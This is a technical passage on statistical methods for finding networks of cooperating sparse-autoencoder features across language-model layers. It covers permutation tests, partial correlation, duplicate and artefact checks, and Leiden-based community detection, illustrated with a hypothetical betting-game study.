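A loss in round 3 of a game is still in the prompt in round 4, so features that respond to it may stay active. In an extreme case, the 10,000 decisions come from 500 games of 20 rounds, and every feature is either active for a whole game or silent for all of it. Counted by game, A is active in 10, B in 15 and both in 3, compared with 0.3 expected by chance. Phi, Jaccard and PMI are the same as before, but $z$ falls from 22.6 to 5.1.

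Even 5.1 overstates the evidence, because the normal distribution is a poor approximation when the expected count is so small. The exact probability of three or more shared games is about 0.0023. Such a pair would pass Benjamini-Hochberg only if about 2,250 pairs had p-values at least that low. Real features will usually fall between full independence and this extreme.

Tokens within a text are related in the same way. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how many consecutive tokens SAE features stay active for in Gemma 2 2B, using the 1,000 most active features in each layer. The average run grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones. If the features had switched on independently at each token, the average would have been below 1.1 at every depth.

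They then shuffled the tokens within each text, which removed most of the growth in run length. Activations at different positions in the same text were still similar, and more so in deeper layers, because some features were common throughout one text and rare in another. Sampling every fiftieth token therefore does not produce independent observations.

A permutation test can account for this dependence. It repeatedly rearranges the data to break the association between the features, and recalculates the coefficient each time to obtain a null distribution. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015), a paper on brain imaging, explains that rearrangements that destroy dependence in the original data do not belong in the null distribution. When each subject contributes several observations, *Permutation inference for the general linear model* recommends rearranging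 whole blocks of observations. Here each game or document is a block, because shuffling single decisions would give a null distribution that is too narrow.

To test features at layer 8 against features at layer 20, the researcher keeps the layer-8 records in place and reassigns the layer-20 records by whole games. The layer-20 record of game 7 might go with the layer-8 record of game 112, round by round. This preserves each feature's runs within a game and the relations among features in the same layer, but breaks any link between the layers. Because the rounds still match, two features that are both more active late in a game will also show that pattern in the rearranged data, so the researcher will not mistake this shared pattern for a specific link.

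This works only if the games are interchangeable. If the experiment used two versions of the prompt, the researcher should swap games only within a version, because otherwise two features that merely respond to the same version will look related. Games that end early through bankruptcy are interchangeable only with games of the same length, unless the researcher first reduces every game to one value per feature.

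With 999 rearrangements, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is too large to survive correction for testing 97,020 pairs if only a few are real. The researcher can instead use the rearranged data to estimate the false discovery rate directly. If 3,000 pairs have a phi above 0.2 in the real data, and an average of 150 do in the rearranged data, then about 5% of the 3,000 are probably false. The researcher can also record the largest coefficient from each rearrangement and accept only pairs whose coefficients exceed the 95th percentile of these maximums, which limits the probability of any false discovery to 5%.

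Permutation removes chance associations. It leaves those that come from a common cause, which need other methods, such as partial correlation.

### Computing and storing the counts

Winnicki and colleagues record whether each feature is on or off in a matrix $X$, with a row for each piece of text and a column for each feature. The product $X^{\top}X$ gives the number of texts in which each pair of features is on together. For pairs across layers 8 and 20, the product is $X_8^{\top}X_{20}$. The diagonal of $X^{\top}X$ contains each feature's own count, so the matrix and the number of rows are enough to calculate phi, Jaccard and PMI.

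A record of 441 features over 10,000 decisions, at one bit per feature per decision, takes up only about half a megabyte. It is best to keep the full record, with a game number for every row, because block permutation cannot be done from the totals alone.

Comparing whole SAEs is harder because there are too many activations to save. Balcells and colleagues had about three trillion, from about 300,000 features and 10 million tokens. They processed small batches, kept running counts, sums and sums of squares, and calculated the coefficients from these at the end. The results for 11 pairs of layers and four measures took up about 100 gigabytes, and the researchers set every value below 0.1 to zero.

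Because few features are active on each token, a program can list the active ones and update only the counts for their pairs. In the SAE that Li and colleagues used, an average of 41 features are active per token. If 41 are active in each of two layers, the token adds to only 1,681 of about 268 million possible pair counts. Zeros that the program doesn't store still count towards $N$, and leaving them out would change phi and PMI.

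Many studies first remove features that are too rare or too common, and the choice affects what they can find. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, dropped features that were active in fewer than about 3% of sentences in Gemma models, or 1% in Llama. They also dropped those that responded too broadly, using the index

$$G = 1-\frac{\operatorname{mean}(|x|)^2}{\operatorname{mean}(x^2)}$$

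For an on-off feature, $G$ is the share of sentences in which the feature is inactive. A feature that matters only in a rare kind of failure could fall below the 3% limit, so a study of risk should exempt features from this limit if they have already passed an intervention test.

### What cross-layer studies have found

Balcells and colleagues made one of the first large comparisons of features across layers. They compared every feature in each layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, with every feature in the next layer, about six billion pairs. They used Pearson's correlation, Jaccard similarity and two conditional rates. "Sufficiency" was how often the later feature was active when the earlier one was, and "necessity" was how often the earlier feature was active when the later one was. Despite their names, both rates measure only coactivation, not the effect of an intervention.

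They treated a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 as a sign that a feature had passed through to the next layer. They chose this cut-off after a person compared the labels of many pairs. Many features met this threshold. A panic feature, for example, correlated at 0.96 or higher with its successor at each step from layer 0 to layer 5. The highest correlations may therefore come from one signal that the residual stream carries forward, so researchers looking for cooperation should be suspicious of them.

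Other pairs resembled logic gates. A layer-2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer-1 features were also active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This looks like an AND gate, but an earlier feature can have a high "necessity" just because it is very common. A feature that is active on every token has a "necessity" of 1 for all later features, so "necessity" needs to be compared with how often the earlier feature is active overall.

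The paper also warns that a correlation may be spurious when a pair of features has fewer than about ten shared activations. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs had ten or fewer in a sample of 2 million tokens, and 86% still did with 10 million. Increasing the sample from 10 million to 100 million tokens changed the Pearson correlations by only 0.00019 on average, which the paper cites as evidence that 10 million are enough. But most of the correlations are close to zero at either sample size, so the average could hide large changes in pairs that are rarely active together. The minimum of ten should also apply to independent units, such as games, since the 60 shared decisions in the extreme betting example came from only three games.

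To check whether correlation indicated influence, Balcells and colleagues removed the earlier feature in a sample of pairs and measured the change in the later one. On all four measures, more similar pairs showed a larger average effect, but the relation was weak, and weakest for Jaccard. Removing one feature at a time would have missed redundant causes. The study covered only adjacent layers, so it could not have found a direct link between distant layers, such as layers 8 and 20 of a larger model.

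In 2025, Deng and colleagues grouped features by their correlations over the tokens of a single prompt. They considered only features that were among the five most active at some token, and removed those that were active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. Each prompt had only four short sentences. Two features that are each active once, on the same token, have a correlation of exactly 1. This can happen by chance in so little text, so the cut-off of 0.9 does little to rule out coincidence. The evidence that some of the groups matter comes from the team's ablation and steering tests.

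Sun and colleagues (2026) compared groups of features instead of single features. They divided the features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 groups, many of which could span several layers, and correlated the groups' activity over the tokens of each answer. They applied Fisher's transformation, $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which makes correlations easier to average. They then compared the averages for two kinds of answer, such as successful refusals and answers that complied with a harmful request.

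This design treats each answer as one observation, so it does not count the answer's tokens as independent evidence. It also tests whether two groups are more closely linked when the model fails than when it behaves well, which is a more useful question for risk. However, the correlation within a short answer is noisy, and two groups that change slowly can rise together there by chance.

Some researchers match features across layers by the similarity of their decoder directions, without measuring coactivation. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) did this in a model of gene activity in single cells, although it used PMI over 4 million token positions within each layer. It found a match in the adjacent layer for only 2–3% of features. A model can carry the same information in a different direction from one layer to the next, so the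 low figure does not show that the layers are largely unrelated. Balcells and colleagues also tried decoder similarity in GPT-2, but dropped it after unpromising early results. They note the same weakness, and add that the measure does not take into account the data that pass through the model.

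## Ruling out duplicates, common causes and dictionary artefacts

Two features can correlate far more than chance would predict without interacting. They may be copies of one signal, something in the prompt may activate both, or SAE training may have created the correlation. Researchers can check for all three before using compute on interventions.

### Copies of one signal

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so when the residual stream carries a signal through ten layers, ten SAEs can each learn it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that carries two features through five layers and combines them into a third along the way. Separate SAEs would find 13 features there, and most of the links between them would mean only that a feature persisted into the next layer.

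The quickest check is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions,

$$\cos(w_i,w_j)=\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated directions. Researchers often count 0.7 or more as a match. The calculation needs only the SAEs' weights, but it can miss copies. Lindsey and colleagues found that features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, yet still drifted substantially.

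Cosine similarity can also overcount copies. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google started every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, from the same random seed. They suspect this contributed to the good matches between adjacent layers in *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which paired features using only their weights.

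Two features can be related even when their decoder similarity is low. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied triples of features in Pythia-160M: one from the residual stream before layer 8, one from the output of that layer's MLP, and one from the stream afterwards. In 38,125 triples, removing the MLP feature changed the last feature by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of these, neither of the other two features reached a similarity of 0.7 with the last one. The figure was 54% in Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples. Decoder similarity is useful for removing copies, but a search for links that relied on it would miss many cases in which a layer computes something new.

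A second check is whether a suspected copy is active on the same tokens as the original, with proportional strength, in recipes and news reports as well as in betting prompts. In GPT-2 small, copies are common but don't account for most features. At the 0.95 threshold that Balcells and colleagues used, more than half of the features in a typical layer had no counterpart in the next, and in later layers the share rose to 80%.

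If the two checks disagree, the researcher can multiply the earlier feature's decoder direction by the later feature's encoder weights, a method Laptev and colleagues describe for finding a feature's ancestors. Multiplying the result by the earlier feature's activation estimates how much input the later feature would get if the layers in between did nothing. If this estimate accounts for nearly all of the later feature's input, copying is enough to explain the correlation.

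### Merging the copies

A crosscoder avoids most of this matching by learning one set of features for all layers at once. With $a^{\ell}(x)$ for the activity at layer $\ell$, Lindsey and colleagues define it as

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a^{\ell}(x)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{\ell}(x)=W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x)+b^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for every layer, so it can follow a signal that drifts. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder achieved a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, which indicates a lot of redundancy between layers. It needed about twice as much training compute to reach a given loss.

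A crosscoder merges signals that are active on the same inputs, so it can also merge the separate features in a very reliable chain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* distinguishes a signal that persists from one that several layers build together, and notes that a feature that grows gradually across layers could be either. Failure to merge is also only weak evidence that features are distinct, because *fmxcoders* (2026) argues that standard crosscoders have a structural weakness in learning cross-layer features. It proposes a version that hides randomly chosen layers during training, which penalises features that depend on only one layer.

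Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, merge repeated computation in a similar way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) compares them with transcoders trained separately for each layer, using the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". The separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version replaced with features at layer 1. In the graphs for one capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with the separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer version.

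The cross-layer transcoder removed an apparent interaction between features along with the copies. The separate transcoders had shown Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other through the layers. If the model works this way, the cross-layer version hid the sort of coordination that researchers are looking for. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known two-step calculation. The transcoder reproduced the output by going straight from the input to the answer, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this shortcut. It is safer to use merged features to spot copies and separate ones for the intervention tests.

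### Common causes in the prompt

Suppose features $A$ and $B$ are not copies, but the researcher suspects that some property of the prompt, $Z$, activates both. The partial correlation measures what remains of their correlation when $Z$ is held fixed:

$$r_{AB\cdot Z}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AZ}\,r_{BZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AZ}^2)(1-r_{BZ}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation equals the correlation between the parts of $A$ and $B$ that a linear regression on $Z$ can't predict. If each feature correlates 0.8 with $Z$ and they have nothing else in common, they correlate $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ with each other. The numerator is then $0.64-0.64=0$, so the partial correlation is 0. If they instead correlated 0.75 with each other, the partial correlation would be $0.11/0.36\approx0.31$, and $Z$ would explain only part of the link.

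The result depends on measuring $Z$ well. If the researcher has only a noisy measure of $Z$, which correlates 0.7 with each feature instead of 0.8, the partial correlation becomes $(0.64-0.49)/0.51\approx0.29$, even though the features still have no link apart from $Z$. Using another SAE feature as the control risks this error, because SAE features are often noisy measures of what their labels describe. Facts recorded with the prompt are better controls, such as its wording or, in a betting game, the balance and round number. If $Z$ takes only a few values, the researcher can calculate the correlation separately at each value, which also removes any nonlinear influence of $Z$.

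A chain from $A$ through $Z$ to $B$ can produce the same three correlations as a common cause, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, and the formula can't distinguish the two. If there is a chain, holding $Z$ fixed removes a real connection. For a first test, $Z$ should therefore be a property of the prompt that is already determined before the model computes either feature. Both features must also still vary when $Z$ is held fixed. Among prompts that all report a loss, a "has just lost money" feature may hardly change, so its partial correlation would depend on a few unusual prompts.

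### Controlling for all the other features

Researchers often can't name every possible common cause. Nodewise LASSO uses the other features as controls instead. For each feature $j$, it fits a regression that predicts the feature's activation $x_{tj}$ in observation $t$ from all the others, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_t\Big(x_{tj}-\beta_{j0}-\sum_{k\neq j}\beta_{jk}\,x_{tk}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{k\neq j}|\beta_{jk}|$$

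The second term penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero. A nonzero $\beta_{jk}$ suggests that feature $k$ helps to predict feature $j$ even when the regression includes the other features. Nearly identical features need merging first, because LASSO tends to keep one of a pair and drop the other more or less arbitrarily.

In a proof-of-concept experiment, one researcher applied the method to an SAE with 131,000 features at layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. The procedure selected candidate neighbours by correlation, then kept only links that appeared in both directions. The researcher repeated it on 30 random samples of text and ran a null trial for each, shuffling every feature's activations separately.

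| Samples in which a link appeared | Links found | Links expected from the null trials |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Links found in only one sample were almost worthless, and requiring links to appear in a second sample removed most of the false ones. The 302 most stable links joined 227 features. Some of these features formed small grammatical groups, such as nine features for possessive pronouns, but many of the smallest groups seemed to consist of duplicates. Link strength was only weakly related to decoder similarity.

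These controls deal with chance better than with common causes. Shuffling each feature separately destroys its runs within a text, so the null trials may underestimate the number of false links. All the samples came from one dataset, and a topic that no SAE feature captures could still connect two features in every sample. The experiment covered a single layer, so it didn't test whether the method works across layers.

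### When a control creates a link

Adding a control can make the analysis worse if both features affect it. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are unrelated, each is active in half of 400 decisions, and the model raises its bet whenever at least one is active. Each of the four combinations then occurs 100 times, and the model raises in all but the 100 decisions where neither is active. The phi coefficient between $A$ and $B$ is 0 over all the decisions but −0.5 among the 300 raises, because $B$ must be active in any raise where $A$ is inactive. If $B$ had discouraged raising instead, the false correlation could have been positive.

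Calculating correlations only over risky decisions leads to this mistake. Nodewise LASSO can too, since it controls for all the other features, including those that $A$ and $B$ helped to activate. When testing a link between features at layers 8 and 20, researchers should not control for the bet itself or any feature after layer 20. They can control for features between the two layers if the question is whether the link is direct, but doing so may hide an indirect link that runs through those features.

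### Splitting, absorption and hedging

The set of features that an SAE learns, its dictionary, depends partly on the SAE's size and training. In *feature splitting*, a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several specific ones, which can make a strong link look weaker. If a loss feature and a raise feature are active in the same 200 of 10,000 decisions, their phi is 1. If the loss feature then splits evenly into "small loss" and "large loss", each active in 100 of those decisions, each has a phi of only 0.70 with the raise feature. The two halves have a phi of −0.01 with each other, so they look unrelated.

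In *feature absorption*, a general feature is inactive where a more specific one is active. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature for American cities that is inactive on "New York" and "Detroit", which have their own features. Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. The SAE can then use one fewer active feature by representing both concepts with the specific one. As a result, two concepts that always occur together can appear never to do so in the SAE's activations.

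*Feature hedging* has the opposite effect. An SAE with too few features to represent everything in the model mixes part of one thing into the feature for another. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with a one-feature SAE and data containing two perpendicular true features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Ideally, the SAE would represent $f_1$ and ignore $f_2$.

| Relation between the true features | Chance of $f_2$ with $f_1$ / without $f_1$ | What the single SAE feature learned |
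|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 / 0.2 | $f_1$ alone |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 / 0 | $f_1$ plus some of $f_2$ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 / 0.1 | $f_1$ plus some of $f_2$, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 / 0.2 | $f_1$ minus some of $f_2$ |

A simplified calculation explains the pattern. If the SAE feature is active exactly when $f_1$ is present, squared error is smallest when the feature adds to $f_1$ the average amount of $f_2$ present with $f_1$ minus the average amount present without it. This difference is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in the four rows. An SAE with two features recovered both true features in the positively and negatively correlated cases, so correlation distorts the learned features here only when the SAE is too narrow.

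To look for hedging in real models, the team added 64 features to existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and continued training. If the old features had been hedging, their directions should lose some of what the new features took over. This happened most in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but also to some extent in those with 65,536. In one case, a new feature for stylesheets in web pages took part of its direction from an old feature for "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in links to stylesheets.

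Hedging affects interventions as well as correlations. If the "raise the bet" feature contains some of the loss direction, subtracting the feature also removes part of the loss signal. An experimenter could mistake this removal for one feature influencing another.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, extended these tests to artificial data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features. They scored SAEs with F1, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE type reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the known answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so most of the information the SAEs missed was present in the data. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 but generally improved reconstruction, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has separated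 correlated features.

The data are simpler than a real model's activity, and nobody knows how strongly the true features of a language model correlate. Still, a benchmark with known correlations would let researchers test a method for finding links before they trust it on a language model.

### Retraining with another seed, width or type

A link that depends on one SAE is weak evidence of a network. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same feature in the other SAE. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Many of the others had convincing labels, so a good label does little to show that a feature will appear again under a different seed.

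In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and got a more encouraging result using a looser rule that compared only decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features had less effect on the model's predictions, which suggests that features with a demonstrated causal effect will tend to be more reproducible. The unstable features seldom reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run.

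Researchers can test a link by retraining the SAEs at both layers with new seeds, finding the matching features and recalculating the partial correlation. If a feature has no match, the link remains unresolved, because several new features may have replaced it. Researchers can use a regression to check whether these new features jointly predict the old feature's activation, and then test the link using the predicted activation.

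Retraining with a new seed won't expose hedging, since the same training objective tends to produce the same mixture again. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with 15 features and matched 93.3% of them between runs, but high reproducibility at that size doesn't rule out hedging. Changing the width is more informative. A false link due to hedging should weaken in a wider SAE, while a link that splitting has divided should become stronger in a narrower one.

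Repeating the analysis with a different type of SAE tests whether a link between features depends on the sparsity rule. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features active, so one feature can displace another. Gerasimov and colleagues found that older SAEs, which penalise total activation instead, had almost no unstable features at a similar level of sparsity, but explained 83% of the variation in the model's activity, compared with 89% for TopK. A link that appears with both types is less likely to come from either rule.

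### A decision sequence for one pair

In a hypothetical betting study, a layer-10 feature labelled "target sum to reach" has a correlation of 0.55 with a layer-22 feature labelled "raise the bet". Both features have passed single-feature intervention tests, and the correlation has passed a permutation test that kept whole games together.

1. *Check for a copy.* The decoder similarity is 0.08, and in ordinary text the activations correlate at only 0.04, so the researchers keep the features separate. If both figures had been high, they would have merged the pair and counted it once.

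2. *Hold the prompt fixed.* Half of the prompts told the model to reach a target sum. This instruction correlates 0.7 with the first feature and 0.5 with the second, which gives a partial correlation of $(0.55-0.35)/\sqrt{0.51\times0.75}\approx0.32$. Controlling for balance and round number as well reduces it to 0.28. Had it fallen to zero, the researchers would have dropped the link but kept both features for joint removal, since features with a common cause can still be redundant or synergistic.

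3. *Change the seed.* Both features return in eight of ten retrainings, with partial correlations between 0.22 and 0.33. The other two runs are unresolved.

4. *Change the width and type.* In an SAE twice as wide, the layer-10 feature splits into "the prompt names a target" and "the balance is close to the target". Only the second still has a link with "raise the bet", at 0.31, and a different SAE type gives a similar figure. The researchers replace the original feature with this more specific one, repeat its single-feature test, and enter the new pair as a candidate link.

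## Grouping correlated features into candidate networks

After merging copies and dropping misleading links, researchers have a table with one value for each pair of features. They treat this table as a graph, with each feature as a node and each sufficiently strong relation as an edge. An algorithm searches the graph for sets of features with many edges among them. Researchers use these sets, called candidate networks, to choose which combinations to test first.

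### Deciding what counts as an edge

The simplest rule is to join two features when their correlation exceeds a cut-off. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, advise against relying on a single cut-off, because there is no agreed way to choose one and the results often depend on it. In one of their examples, a cut-off of 0.5 correctly removes an indirect correlation of 0.4 between two nodes that are both strongly linked to a third, but it also removes direct links of 0.3 and 0.4 elsewhere in the graph. They recommend repeating the analysis over a wide range of cut-offs, or keeping each correlation as the weight of its edge. Using partial correlations or nodewise LASSO to define the edges can reduce the number of indirect links.

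A cut-off based on p-values favours features that are often active. Suppose two pairs of features each overlap twice as often as chance predicts. If the features in the first pair are active in 200 and 300 of 10,000 decisions, their overlap is 2.5 standard deviations above chance. If those in the second pair are active in 2,000 and 3,000, their overlap is 33 standard deviations above chance. A strict test would keep only the second pair, so an edge should require a minimum strength as well as a low p-value.

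Another option is to drop the frequent features, as Deng and colleagues did. This makes the groups easier to interpret, but it can discard important features. In their preliminary experiments, ablating the frequent features made the model's output incoherent.

Negative edges need a separate rule. A feature for reckless betting and a feature for caution may exclude each other, but sparse features can't have a strongly negative phi. If one is active in 200 of 10,000 decisions, the other in 300, and they never overlap, phi is only −0.025. A cut-off of 0.2 on the absolute value of phi would miss this pair. If the features were independent, the probability of no overlap would be about 0.002, so a permutation test is more likely to detect the pair.

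Most grouping methods are designed for positive edges. Taking absolute values would group the reckless and cautious features as if they were active together, while setting negative values to zero would discard the relation between them. Forming groups from the positive edges and listing mutually exclusive pairs separately is safer, since one feature in a pair may be suppressing the other.

### Two ways to score a grouping

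*Modularity* compares the edges inside each group with the number expected by chance:

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{e_c}{m}-\gamma\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $e_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $K_c$ is the sum of its members' edge counts. The squared term approximates the share of edges that would fall inside the group if every feature kept its number of edges but had random partners. This corrects for features with many edges. The resolution setting $\gamma$ is 1 in the standard version, and higher values produce more, smaller groups.

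The *Constant Potts Model* uses the number of features in each group, $n_c$:

$$H=\sum_c\left[e_c-\gamma\binom{n_c}{2}\right]$$

The binomial term is the number of pairs in the group. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) explains that $\gamma$ acts as a density threshold. At least a share $\gamma$ of the possible edges should be present inside each group, and a share below $\gamma$ between groups.

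Take six hypothetical features. A, B and C respond to losses and are all joined to one another. D, E and F concern large stakes and are also all joined to one another. One more edge, between C and D, brings the total to seven. With standard modularity, a single group of six scores $1-1=0$, while the two triangles score $6/7-1/2\approx0.36$. Changing $\gamma$ changes which grouping scores best:

| Grouping | Best for modularity when γ is | Best for Constant Potts when γ is |
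|---|---|---|
| All six together | below 0.29 | below 0.11 |
| ABC and DEF | 0.29 to 2.33 | 0.11 to 1 |
| AB, C, D and EF | 2.33 to 3.5 | never |
| Six separate features | above 3.5 | above 1 |

The Constant Potts limits come from the edge densities. One of the nine possible edges between the triangles is present, so the lower limit is 0.11. All possible edges within each triangle are present, so the upper limit is 1.

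### The Leiden algorithm, step by step

Six features can be grouped in 203 ways, so a computer can try them all. With hundreds of features, trying every grouping is impossible, so researchers use a search method such as the three-phase Leiden algorithm, introduced by Traag and colleagues.

1. *Move single features.* Each feature starts in its own group and waits in a queue in random order. The algorithm takes the first feature and moves it to the group that raises the score most, if any does. With Constant Potts and $\gamma=0.5$, a feature on its own that joins a group gains 1 for each edge to the group and loses 0.5 for each member. Suppose A comes first and joins B, for a gain of 0.5. C then gains 1 by joining A and B, compared with 0.5 for joining D. D would lose 0.5 by joining the loss group, so it joins E instead, and F follows. When a feature moves, its neighbours outside the new group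 go back into the queue. C therefore gets a second visit after D's move, but stays where it is.

2. *Refine the groups.* Within each group, the algorithm separates all the features again and merges them in a partly random way, favouring merges that raise the score more. A group with weak internal links may come out in several pieces. A triangle with all its edges has no weak point at which to split.

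3. *Combine and repeat.* Each refined piece becomes a single node, and the algorithm starts again on the smaller graph. Merging the two triangles would gain one edge but cost $0.5\times9=4.5$, so the search stops with ABC and DEF.

The second phase corrects a defect in the older Louvain algorithm. If one feature connects two halves of a group and then moves to another group, Louvain can leave the halves together with no edge between them. In tests by Traag and colleagues, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected, and up to 25% were badly connected. Leiden guarantees that every group is connected, but it may not find the best possible score, so different random orders can give different groups.

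### Why random data produce groups

A high modularity score is weak evidence that the groups are real. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reports that a large random graph in which every node has three edges almost always has a modularity between 0.667 and 0.790. The two triangles, which are obvious groups, score only 0.36. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo) explains that some parts of a random graph have extra edges by chance, and that the huge number of possible groupings magnifies the effect. An algorithm that searches for the best grouping will find these accidental clusters.

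The right comparison for the result is the best modularity that the same algorithm can reach on a graph without real groups. A random grouping of the same graph is too weak a baseline. McDiarmid and Skerman show that its expected modularity is below zero, so almost anything an algorithm finds will look impressive next to it.

### Checking the groups

One such graph comes from *rewiring*, which gives each feature random partners but keeps its number of edges. If the real graph scores no higher than most rewired ones, the number of edges each feature has is enough to explain the groups. Small graphs can hardly pass this test. The six-feature example can be rewired in 54 ways without duplicate edges, and six of these again produce two triangles joined by one edge, so a random rewiring has a one-in-nine chance of matching the original score.

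For larger graphs, rewiring is too lenient a test. If A correlates strongly with B, and B with C, then A and C must correlate too, so even noise produces more triangles in a correlation graph than in a rewired one. Masuda and colleagues recommend shuffling the original data instead. For betting data, the researcher can shuffle the order of whole games separately for each feature, rebuild the graph and run Leiden again. The real and shuffled graphs should have the same number of edges, because very sparse random graphs can have a modularity close to 1.

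A trend shared by all features can hide groups. If every feature is more active late in a game, all the correlations may be positive and the algorithm may return one large group. Masuda and colleagues describe a version of modularity that subtracts the correlations expected from noise and from a shared trend. In data from the biological clock of mice, it revealed two groups of neurons with opposite activity, which standard modularity had missed.

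This method estimates noise from the eigenvalues of the correlation table, which measure how much variation each shared pattern explains. With $N$ features and $L$ independent observations, noise alone should produce eigenvalues up to about $(1+\sqrt{N/L})^2$. For 441 features and 10,000 decisions, the limit is 1.46, but if only the 500 games are independent, it rises to 3.76. Shuffled data give a safer limit for sparse features, whose values are far from normally distributed.

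*Resampling* tests whether the groups are stable, since one edge can change the groups even when it barely changes the modularity of a large graph. The researcher draws whole games at random with replacement, repeats the analysis on a few hundred such samples, and records how often each pair of features ends up in the same group. Pairs that separate in many of the samples are poor candidates for a joint test.

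Researchers should also try several resolutions, because standard modularity can miss small groups in large graphs. If a connected part of the graph has no edges to the rest and fewer than $\sqrt{2m}$ internal edges, the grouping with the highest modularity never divides it. Standard modularity separates the two triangles when they are the whole graph. If unrelated features bring the total to 25 edges or more, it merges the triangles, even though their six features are unchanged.

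The Constant Potts Model avoids this problem, according to *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (2011), but the researcher still has to choose $\gamma$. In *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* (2008), Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues studied a related method with an adjustable resolution. They found no general principle for choosing the value, and no single value seemed to find all the groups when their sizes varied widely. Groups that persist over a wide range of settings are therefore better candidates than those that appear at only one.

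Leiden assigns each feature to exactly one group, but a feature may belong to several. For example, a loss feature could contribute both to chasing losses and to deciding to stop. A feature that alternates between two groups across the resamples is best included in the intervention tests for both.

### Why finding no groups does not prove independence

If every feature has an edge to every other, modularity is highest when all the features are in one group, and that score is zero. A single large network can therefore be mistaken for a failure to find groups.

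Features can also work together without being correlated. Suppose two features are active on unrelated sets of prompts, and either one is enough to make the model raise its bet. They are redundant whenever both are active, but their correlation is zero and the graph has no edge between them. Synergistic pairs can be uncorrelated too. The graph also misses features that are active on every betting prompt, because an on-off record that never changes has no correlation with anything. Researchers should therefore test some features from different groups together, along with some that belong to no group.

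### From shared topics to causal tests

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested whether features that are active together also have similar decoder directions. They grouped the layer-12 features of Gemma 2 2B by coactivation across 50,000 documents, using spectral clustering, which requires the researcher to choose the number of groups. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English group split roughly into short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers.

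The team also grouped the features by direction alone and compared these groups with the coactivation groups. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels. A classifier also predicted a feature's coactivation group from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions. Coactivation and direction are clearly related, but these results do not show that the groups have natural boundaries. If features varied gradually from mathematical to conversational, cutting the range in two would also produce agreement. The groups follow the topic of the text, and the study did not intervene on them.

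Interventions were central to the study that Deng and colleagues presented at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. They grouped features into connected components instead of using Leiden, so any features joined by a chain of edges belonged to the same group. This method would put all six features of the earlier example in one group, because one edge connects the triangles. The high cut-off of 0.9 makes such accidental connections less likely.

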